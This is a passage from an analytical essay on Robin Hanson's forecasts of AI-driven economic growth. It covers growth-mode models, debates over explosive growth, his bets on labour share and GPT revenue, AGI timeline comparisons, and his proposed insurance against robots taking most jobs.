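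Hanson's forecasts have varied over the years. In June 1998, his *Long-Run Growth Trends* put the change within about fifty years, with a doubling time between one month and four years. The machine-intelligence paper cited a median forecast of a one- to two-year doubling time around 2025, which did not happen. In *Flexible Law Wins*, a later post on Overcoming Bias, he called the transition "already overdue" and expected it within a century or so, with doubling every few weeks or less. By 2023, in the Overcoming Bias post *AI Risk Again*, he expected a transition of about a decade sometime in the "next few centuries", after which the economy might double every few months or faster. He considered AI the most likely cause, and pointed out that a fully automated factory could already double in a few months. The latest forecast is more plausible than the one from 2000, but it is unlikely to be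 refuted within the lifetime of anyone now alive.

### How much history can support

The obvious objection is that three transitions, one of them in the size of animal brains, are a tiny sample. Hanson replied in the Spectrum article that it would be foolish to expect every pattern to continue, but also to ignore the few available. In Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth*, Holden Karnofsky mostly agrees. He sees no strong reason for growth modes to follow a regular pattern, but finds Hanson's extrapolation reasonable as a best guess. This supports taking a fourth mode seriously, but gives much less support to an estimate in weeks.

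The early data are also very weak. Ben Garfinkel, who has questioned several accounts of long-run growth, points out that population figures for most of the world are guesswork even between 1500 and 1800. He thinks pre-industrial growth may have been too irregular to fit any simple curve. Hanson's hunting mode has only two data points before 10,000 BC, too few to establish much about whether growth between them was steady.

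Hanson concedes in *Testing My Growth Model* (Overcoming Bias) that the data on early eras are "pretty poor", and turns to archaeology for a separate test. His model implies that the move from foraging to farming built up smoothly from about 100,000 years ago, while many scholars had described a sudden creative revolution about 50,000 years ago. He argues that newer finds point to gradual change, including evidence that hunters made stone-tipped spears 200,000 years earlier than archaeologists had thought. These finds count against a sudden revolution, but they would fit almost any account of prehistory in which change was gradual, including one with no distinct growth modes.

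One such account is a single process that keeps accelerating. David Roodman, in research for the foundation Open Philanthropy, found that the world economy has on average grown faster the larger it became. In his model,

growth rate = *s* × (world product)<sup>*B*</sup>

where *s* is a constant. If *B* is zero, growth is exponential. If *B* is above zero, growth speeds up as the economy expands, and world product reaches infinity at a finite date unless something stops it. Roodman estimates *B* at about 0.55 since 10,000 BC, so each doubling of world product has raised the growth rate by nearly half. The usual explanation is a feedback loop in which more people have more ideas, the ideas raise output, and the extra output supports more people.

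Hanson had tried a curve of this kind. The best version reached infinity in 2004 and missed the data by 10% on average, far more than his own models did. But each of his models had eight adjustable parameters, and more flexible formulas usually fit better. When Roodman fitted his model to data up to 1700, it gave only about a one-in-ten chance of output as high as the 1820 figure, and he accepts that growth may have accelerated in bursts.

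Karnofsky argues that choosing between Roodman's and Hanson's views hardly affects the conclusion, because both point to a dramatic acceleration this century. The choice does affect how much warning people would get. If Roodman is right, growth should climb visibly for some time beforehand, whereas on Hanson's view the growth rate could stay steady for generations and then jump within a few years, so decades of ordinary growth would be weak evidence that no jump was coming.

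### Explosive growth in economic models

Economic models can also predict very fast growth without data from prehistory. Economists often define explosive growth as world product growing more than 30% in a year. Tom Davidson argued in 2021 that the old feedback loop broke down around 1900, when rising incomes stopped producing larger populations. If AI lets capital do the work of people, firms can turn extra output into extra workers and researchers, and the loop starts again. Davidson tentatively put the chance of explosive growth this century at 30%, given sufficiently advanced AI.

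How much machines would have to take over depends on the kind of work. Trammell and Korinek, surveying the theory, conclude that automating all production would raise growth dramatically even without automated research. Automating research alone might not be enough. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models an economy with several research sectors. Better technology in one sector speeds up research in the others, and higher output pays for more research. Growth explodes if these two feedback loops together outweigh the tendency of new ideas to become harder to find. In a simple simulation, fully automating software research and just 5% of research in other sectors produces a singularity, in which growth goes to infinity, within six years.

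Physical production may keep the economy from doubling anywhere near as fast as every two weeks. Forethought's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* describes an estimate based on input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from the others. It finds that if labour were free, the economy would double roughly once a year, which is close to the 18-month doubling time in Hanson's machine-intelligence model.

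Much of the disagreement concerns the tasks that machines cannot yet do, which Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, calls weak links. A computer can invert a matrix almost instantly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert. Suppose a product requires ten consecutive steps of equal length, and machines make nine of them instantaneous. Output rises tenfold once, and any further gain depends entirely on the person doing the tenth step. Scarce human work slows growth much less in Hanson's formula. When he kept *h* at 0.05 for services that only people can provide, the doubling time lengthened only from 18 months to 27, because the economy could compensate with more of everything else.

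Jones expects AI to be the most transformative technology of the modern era, according to Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026), but he thinks large gains must wait until machines can do the vast majority of the weak links. Coey's *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) cites a paper by Jones and Christopher Tonetti in which output is just 4% higher by 2040 and a growth explosion might become detectable only after 2100. Davidson and colleagues reply that bottlenecks do not prevent an explosion if machines take over tasks quickly enough. Both results can hold, so the main open question is the speed of automation, which is the subject of Hanson's argument about jobs.

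Samuel Hammond instead argues from experience in the Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to Explosive Growth*. He says rich countries already struggle to sustain growth of about 3% a year, which makes much higher rates less plausible. He still expects AI to accelerate science and technology. His argument is a good reason to doubt that growth will take off easily, but those countries struggled when people did nearly all the research, which Davidson and Hanson expect to change.

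### A bet on growth by 2033

In August 2026 the economist Benjamin Moll and the philosopher William MacAskill turned this disagreement into a bet, and three others joined them. Under the terms in *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), MacAskill's side wins if, in any quarter through the end of 2033, inflation-adjusted US output per person is at least 15% above its previous peak. The peak must be at least a year old, so a rebound from a recession does not count. Only humans count toward the population, even if official statistics later include others.

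MacAskill, Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen staked $60,000 against $240,000 from Moll and Andrew Ho. At those odds, MacAskill's side breaks even on average if the chance of such growth is 20%. Its members may think the chance is higher, because they would collect their winnings in a much richer world, where the money would matter less to them. Growth of 15% a year would double output in about five years, far slower than the growth mode Hanson has in mind. Since he allows a few centuries for that mode to arrive, a win for Moll would not count against him.

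The US economy usually grows by 2% to 3% a year, and Hammond thinks even 3% is hard to sustain. For MacAskill's side to win, output per person would have to grow at least five times as fast for a full year.

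## Hanson's bets, forecasts and job-loss insurance

Hanson was betting on AI's economic effects long before Moll and MacAskill did. In *AI Boom Bet Offers*, Hanson (2014) responded to new warnings about jobs by offering long odds against dramatic change by 2025. He reasoned that if software was about to take over many more jobs, demand for it should rise sharply, and so should demand for the computers that run it. He would have preferred to bet on software sales, and on world rather than US figures, but those statistics seemed hard to find, so he settled on four US measures.

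| Hanson bet that by 2025 | Latest figure he gave | Odds | Break-even chance of losing |
|---|---|---|---|
| The labour share would not fall below 40% | 58% | 12-1 | 7.7% |
| Computer and electronics hardware would not exceed 5% of the economy | 1.56% (2012) | 20-1 | 4.8% |
| Computing and engineering would not exceed 15% of college majors | 7.9% (2010) | 8-1 | 11.1% |
| Computer science majors would not exceed 200,000 | 43,000 (2010) | 10-1 | 9.1% |

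At 12-1, Hanson risked $1,200 to win $100 from Chris Hallquist, who took the bet on the labour share. He would break even on average if his chance of losing was

100 / (1,200 + 100) = 7.7%

so the bet was worth making if he thought the chance was any lower. A Twitter user, harryh, took the hardware bet for $50. The post mentions no takers for the two offers on degrees.

On 1 January 2025 Hanson added a note saying he had won but Hallquist was "nowhere to be found". The note covers only the labour share, and the post gives no closing figures for hardware or degrees, so those outcomes are less certain. Hanson would have lost the hardware bet only if hardware's share had more than tripled, after falling by about a third between 1997 and 2012.

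### The labour share since the bet

Official figures confirm that Hanson won his bet with Hallquist. The labour share fell to 52.8% in the second quarter of 2026, its lowest value since the series began in 1947, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026* (2026). The share therefore cannot have come near 40% while the bet was running. Crosby (2026), in *A new low for American workers*, puts it at 63.9% in early 2000. At the average pace of decline since then, it would take another thirty years to reach 40%.

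Employees' pay and benefits made up 49.6% of gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026, and 2026 may become the first year since 1929 in which they make up less than half (Main Street Independent, *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter*, 2026). Gross domestic income covers the whole economy, including government. Hanson bet on the Bureau's labour share, which covers only businesses outside farming. Nordqvist (2026), in *U.S. businesses produced more per hour*, describes it as labour compensation divided by the value those businesses add. That share was 58% in 2014 and has fallen by about five percentage points in twelve years, so comparing the 58% with 49.6% would exaggerate the decline.

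Hanson did not think automation was the main cause of the decline in the labour share before 2014, and he thought the share might keep falling for other reasons. Its later decline therefore does not count against his view. Because the labour share could fall for other reasons, it was also a poor way to detect automation, and a large fall would have left both sides arguing about the cause.

### How much the wins prove

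Hanson chose thresholds far from the trend. The labour share had dropped six points in the previous decade, and Hallquist would win only if it dropped another eighteen in the next. Many people who took automation more seriously than Hanson would still have expected him to win. Suppose one person put the chance of such a fall at 2% and another put it at 20%. The first gave Hanson a 98% chance of winning and the second gave him 80%, so his win favours the first view by a ratio of only about 1.2 to 1.

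Hanson wanted the hardware bet to track how much hardware Americans bought, but a measure of domestic production can miss imports. An American company that fills a data centre with chips made in Taiwan may spend billions of dollars and add very little to US hardware output. An AI boom could therefore have arrived on time without raising the statistic.

Even so, the bets were worth making because Hanson specified a number, a date and odds, which few of the people issuing warnings in 2014 did. Anyone who seriously expected machines to take most jobs within ten years should have been eager to accept odds of 12-1.

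### The bet on GPT revenue

Hanson took a bigger risk when he bet Alex Tabarrok, a colleague at George Mason, that customers would pay less than $1 billion for language models. He described the bet in the Future of Life Institute's *Robin Hanson on Predicting the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, a podcast interview from the period when people were excited about GPT-3 and the image generator DALL-E. Asked what signs would show that AI was about to transform the economy, Hanson said that technology shares had moved less than in the dot-com boom, and that his study of US occupations had found no revolution. But he thought the most direct sign was whether customers would pay for the new systems.

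In the interview, Hanson recalled the bet's period as "the next 10 years, I guess". The deadline is much earlier in *Will Robin Hanson win a bet*, a question on the forecasting site Metaculus about whether the GPT line of language models will generate less than $1 billion in customer revenue before 2025.

In February 2021 the blogger Scott Alexander wrote in *Metaculus Monday 2/8/21* that forecasters seemed "pretty split", and he thought $1 billion was a reasonable point at which to be 50-50. Hanson said in the interview that the odds were still about even. He took this as support for his wider view, because a billion dollars is tiny compared with the world economy, and people who doubted that the most exciting new technology would earn even that much could hardly expect it to transform the economy soon.

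OpenAI's revenue grew quickly. *When will OpenAI's revenue run rate exceed $10B?*, a prediction market page, quotes the AI writer Leopold Aschenbrenner on reports that OpenAI's sales were running at $1 billion a year in August 2023 and $2 billion a year in February 2024. At those rates, total revenue would have passed $1 billion by about the spring of 2024. OpenAI's revenue for 2024 was about $3.7 billion. Paoli (2025), in *Mark Cuban says OpenAI 'earned every penny' of the $10 billion*, gives a higher figure for that year, $5.5 billion, but this is annualised revenue, which scales up recent sales to a full year.

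The revenue figures clearly show that Hanson lost by a wide margin. When the Metaculus question closed, its 360 forecasters gave him a 0.1% chance of winning. In January 2025 the site still listed the question as waiting for a formal resolution.

This loss is more informative than the win over Hallquist because informed people disagreed about whether GPT would pass $1 billion. If one person had given it a 30% chance and another 70%, the result would favour the second by more than two to one. The bet also concerned the sign that Hanson had called the most direct. He had underestimated demand for a general-purpose AI product, the same mistake that weakened his pipe analogy.

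AI companies' revenue is still far too small to suggest mass job loss. Paoli reports that OpenAI's annualised revenue reached $10 billion in June 2025, roughly a ten-thousandth of the world economy, but it had nearly doubled in about six months. Even people who expect full automation to take a long time have raised their revenue forecasts. In Epoch AI's *Disagreements on AGI timelines*, a speaker who appears to be the researcher Ege Erdil recalls suggesting that AI labs might earn $30 billion to $100 billion a year within ten years. He now expects them to reach that level in 2028 or 2029, in about half the time he first suggested.

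### Forecasts of human-level AI

In a September 2019 interview with AI Impacts, Hanson said that human-level AI was probably at least a century away and perhaps several. He based this estimate on his survey of experienced researchers, but also argued that human-level AI was unlikely to arrive early. If it depended on one breakthrough that could come at any time, and the average wait was two centuries, there would be a 0.5% chance of it every year, starting now. Hanson thought that was high enough to justify preparing now. If it depends on thousands of small advances, good and bad luck mostly cancel out, so the wait might be 10% longer or shorter than expected, and the chance of success within the next few years would be close to zero.

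Hanson argued that progress comes in small steps. His evidence included academic citations, which are spread across many papers rather than concentrated in a few, and the performance of locomotives, which improved fairly smoothly from the nineteenth century on. This argument is reasonable, but it makes surprises unlikely only if his estimate of the remaining distance is about right. Small steps can still cover that distance in twenty years if researchers take them faster than expected, or if fewer are needed than Hanson supposed.

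Hanson later put his median date for human-level AI at roughly 2150, in *When will computers be smarter than humans?*, a set of expert forecasts published by The Blaze. He described his uncertainty as wide but was "pretty sure" that human-level AI would not arrive within thirty years, and offered to bet on it. He pointed out that the world spends much more on human workers than on machines, that computers account for only a small part of the spending on machines, and that AI accounts for a small part of the spending on computers. He wrote that the time to worry would be when AI's share became high, and that so far it had risen very slowly. The share is still low, but OpenAI's sales alone show that it is no longer rising slowly.

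Forecasts from late 2026 give much shorter timelines. Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, put the chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028 at over 50%, with a provisional estimate of 65%, according to Digg's November 2026 report *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot*. Minimal AGI is a lower bar than AI that matches the best experts at everything. In Dwarkesh Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (November 2026), Erdil, who is more cautious, gave a median of 2040 for full automation and about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. Erdil counts as a sceptic in that debate, but his median is 110 years earlier than Hanson's and well within the thirty years that Hanson was willing to bet on.

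Hanson's predictions about how AI would develop look better than his predictions about when. From 2008 he debated Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who warned that a single AI might rapidly improve itself in isolation and overtake the rest of the world, a scenario they called "foom". *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* scores the predictions each made and finds that Hanson did a little better. It gives each point to the person whose followers would have been less surprised by later events.

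Hanson expected AI designs to converge, as most technologies do, which would let developers share improvements. Most leading systems now use one design, the transformer, and an advance in one area often helps in others. Hanson also put more weight on computing power than Yudkowsky did. Yudkowsky thought that clever algorithms mattered much more, and that a 2008 desktop computer could probably run a mind as smart as a human's. Deep learning has depended on enormous increases in computing power to grow.

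Yudkowsky won two of his clearer disagreements with Hanson. Hanson thought well of Cyc, a project to enter human knowledge into a database by hand, but language models have far surpassed it. He also thought brain emulations were slightly more likely than not to come before other forms of AI. That now looks wrong, though he repeated the guess in his forecast for The Blaze.

Other points are harder to award. Yudkowsky has argued that GPT-3 counts against Hanson, who expected AI to need separate training for many narrow subjects. The scorer agrees that simple systems have turned out to be surprisingly general, but could not find a passage in the debate where Yudkowsky clearly predicted this. One reviewer of the post doubted the whole exercise, arguing that a prediction people still dispute after its time has passed may have been closer to astrology than forecasting. The bets avoid that problem.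 A good score on how developers share their work gives little support to a date of 2150. According to the same post, both men thought during the debate that machine intelligence would probably arrive this century, so Hanson's median moved later while AI improved.

### Insurance against losing most jobs

Hanson thinks people should prepare for a sudden loss of most jobs, even though the risk is remote. Most people own little beyond their ability to earn wages, so such a loss could leave them dependent on charity. He proposes that they start buying what he calls robots-take-most-jobs insurance before the danger is obvious, while the insurance is still cheap.

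The plan begins with a precise definition of the event, E. His example is that labour force participation, the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one, falls from above 35% to below 10% in less than ten years, before some date D. Someone then collects assets that should keep their value whether or not this happens, such as index funds of shares, bonds and property around the world. Call a unit of these assets A. A financial firm splits each unit into two claims:

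price of A = price of "A if E" + price of "A if not E"

The firm takes no risk, because exactly one of the claims will become the whole unit. Workers buy "A if E", perhaps a little at a time. Investors who doubt that E will happen buy "A if not E" and in effect sell the insurance.

Suppose a unit costs $100 and "A if E" sells for $5. If machines suddenly take most jobs, a worker who paid $5 owns the whole unit and can sell it to cover living expenses. If date D passes first, the worker's claim is worthless, and an investor who paid $95 owns the unit and has earned about 5% more than someone who bought it outright. As D approaches, workers move to claims with later dates. They can also sell early if E begins to look likely, which would help the first people to lose their jobs.

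The prices also provide a warning of E. In this example, the price of "A if E" is 5% of the price of A, which Hanson reads as the market's probability that E will happen by date D. Claims with different dates would show when traders expect E. If the ratio were 2% for 2035 and 6% for 2045, traders would see a 4% chance of E happening between those dates.

That reading needs some care, because the claims pay in units of A and machines that take most jobs might make those units much more valuable. If investors expected A to be worth three times as much after E, a true probability of 5% would produce a ratio of

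(0.05 × 3) / (0.05 × 3 + 0.95 × 1) = 13.6%

even if they valued a dollar equally in both cases. A sharp rise in the ratio would still be worth noticing, but it could mean that investors had become more optimistic about profits rather than more worried about jobs.

Hanson illustrates the cost with a worker who earns the US median wage, which he gives as $30,000, and faces a 1% risk each year of losing the job to machines. Insurance would cost about 1% of the wage, or $300 a year. That would pay out only one year's wages, and someone who expected never to work again would want much more. Insuring ten years' wages would cost about $3,000 a year, before allowing for any growth in the assets. The definition of E also leaves gaps. If participation fell to 30% and stayed there, a huge number of people would be out of work and the insurance would pay nothing. It also wouldn't help the young workers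 whom firms have recently stopped hiring in occupations exposed to AI.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, objected that if mass unemployment transforms society in bad ways, an insured person still gets hurt. Hanson replied that society would suffer less if more people had insurance. This is a good answer if most workers are covered, but a weaker one for the first buyer. A lone policyholder would pay premiums now and still live among millions of people with no income, who might vote to tax the payout or stop respecting property altogether. The plan therefore works best if large groups join. Hanson suggests that technology firms could buy the claims for their employees, and cities or regions for their residents. He also thinks that regulations may prevent firms from selling split assets to workers, and that most of the effort may go into changing those rules.

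The proposal does not depend on any view about timing. If the risk is ten times smaller than in Hanson's example, the same cover costs $30 a year instead of $300. People who disagree about the risk have more reason to trade, because a worried worker can buy from a sceptic who expects to end up with the asset at a discount. Someone as sure as Hanson that most jobs are safe for decades should be happy to hold "A if not E". But Hanson says he has been unable to interest even people who are very worried about AI.
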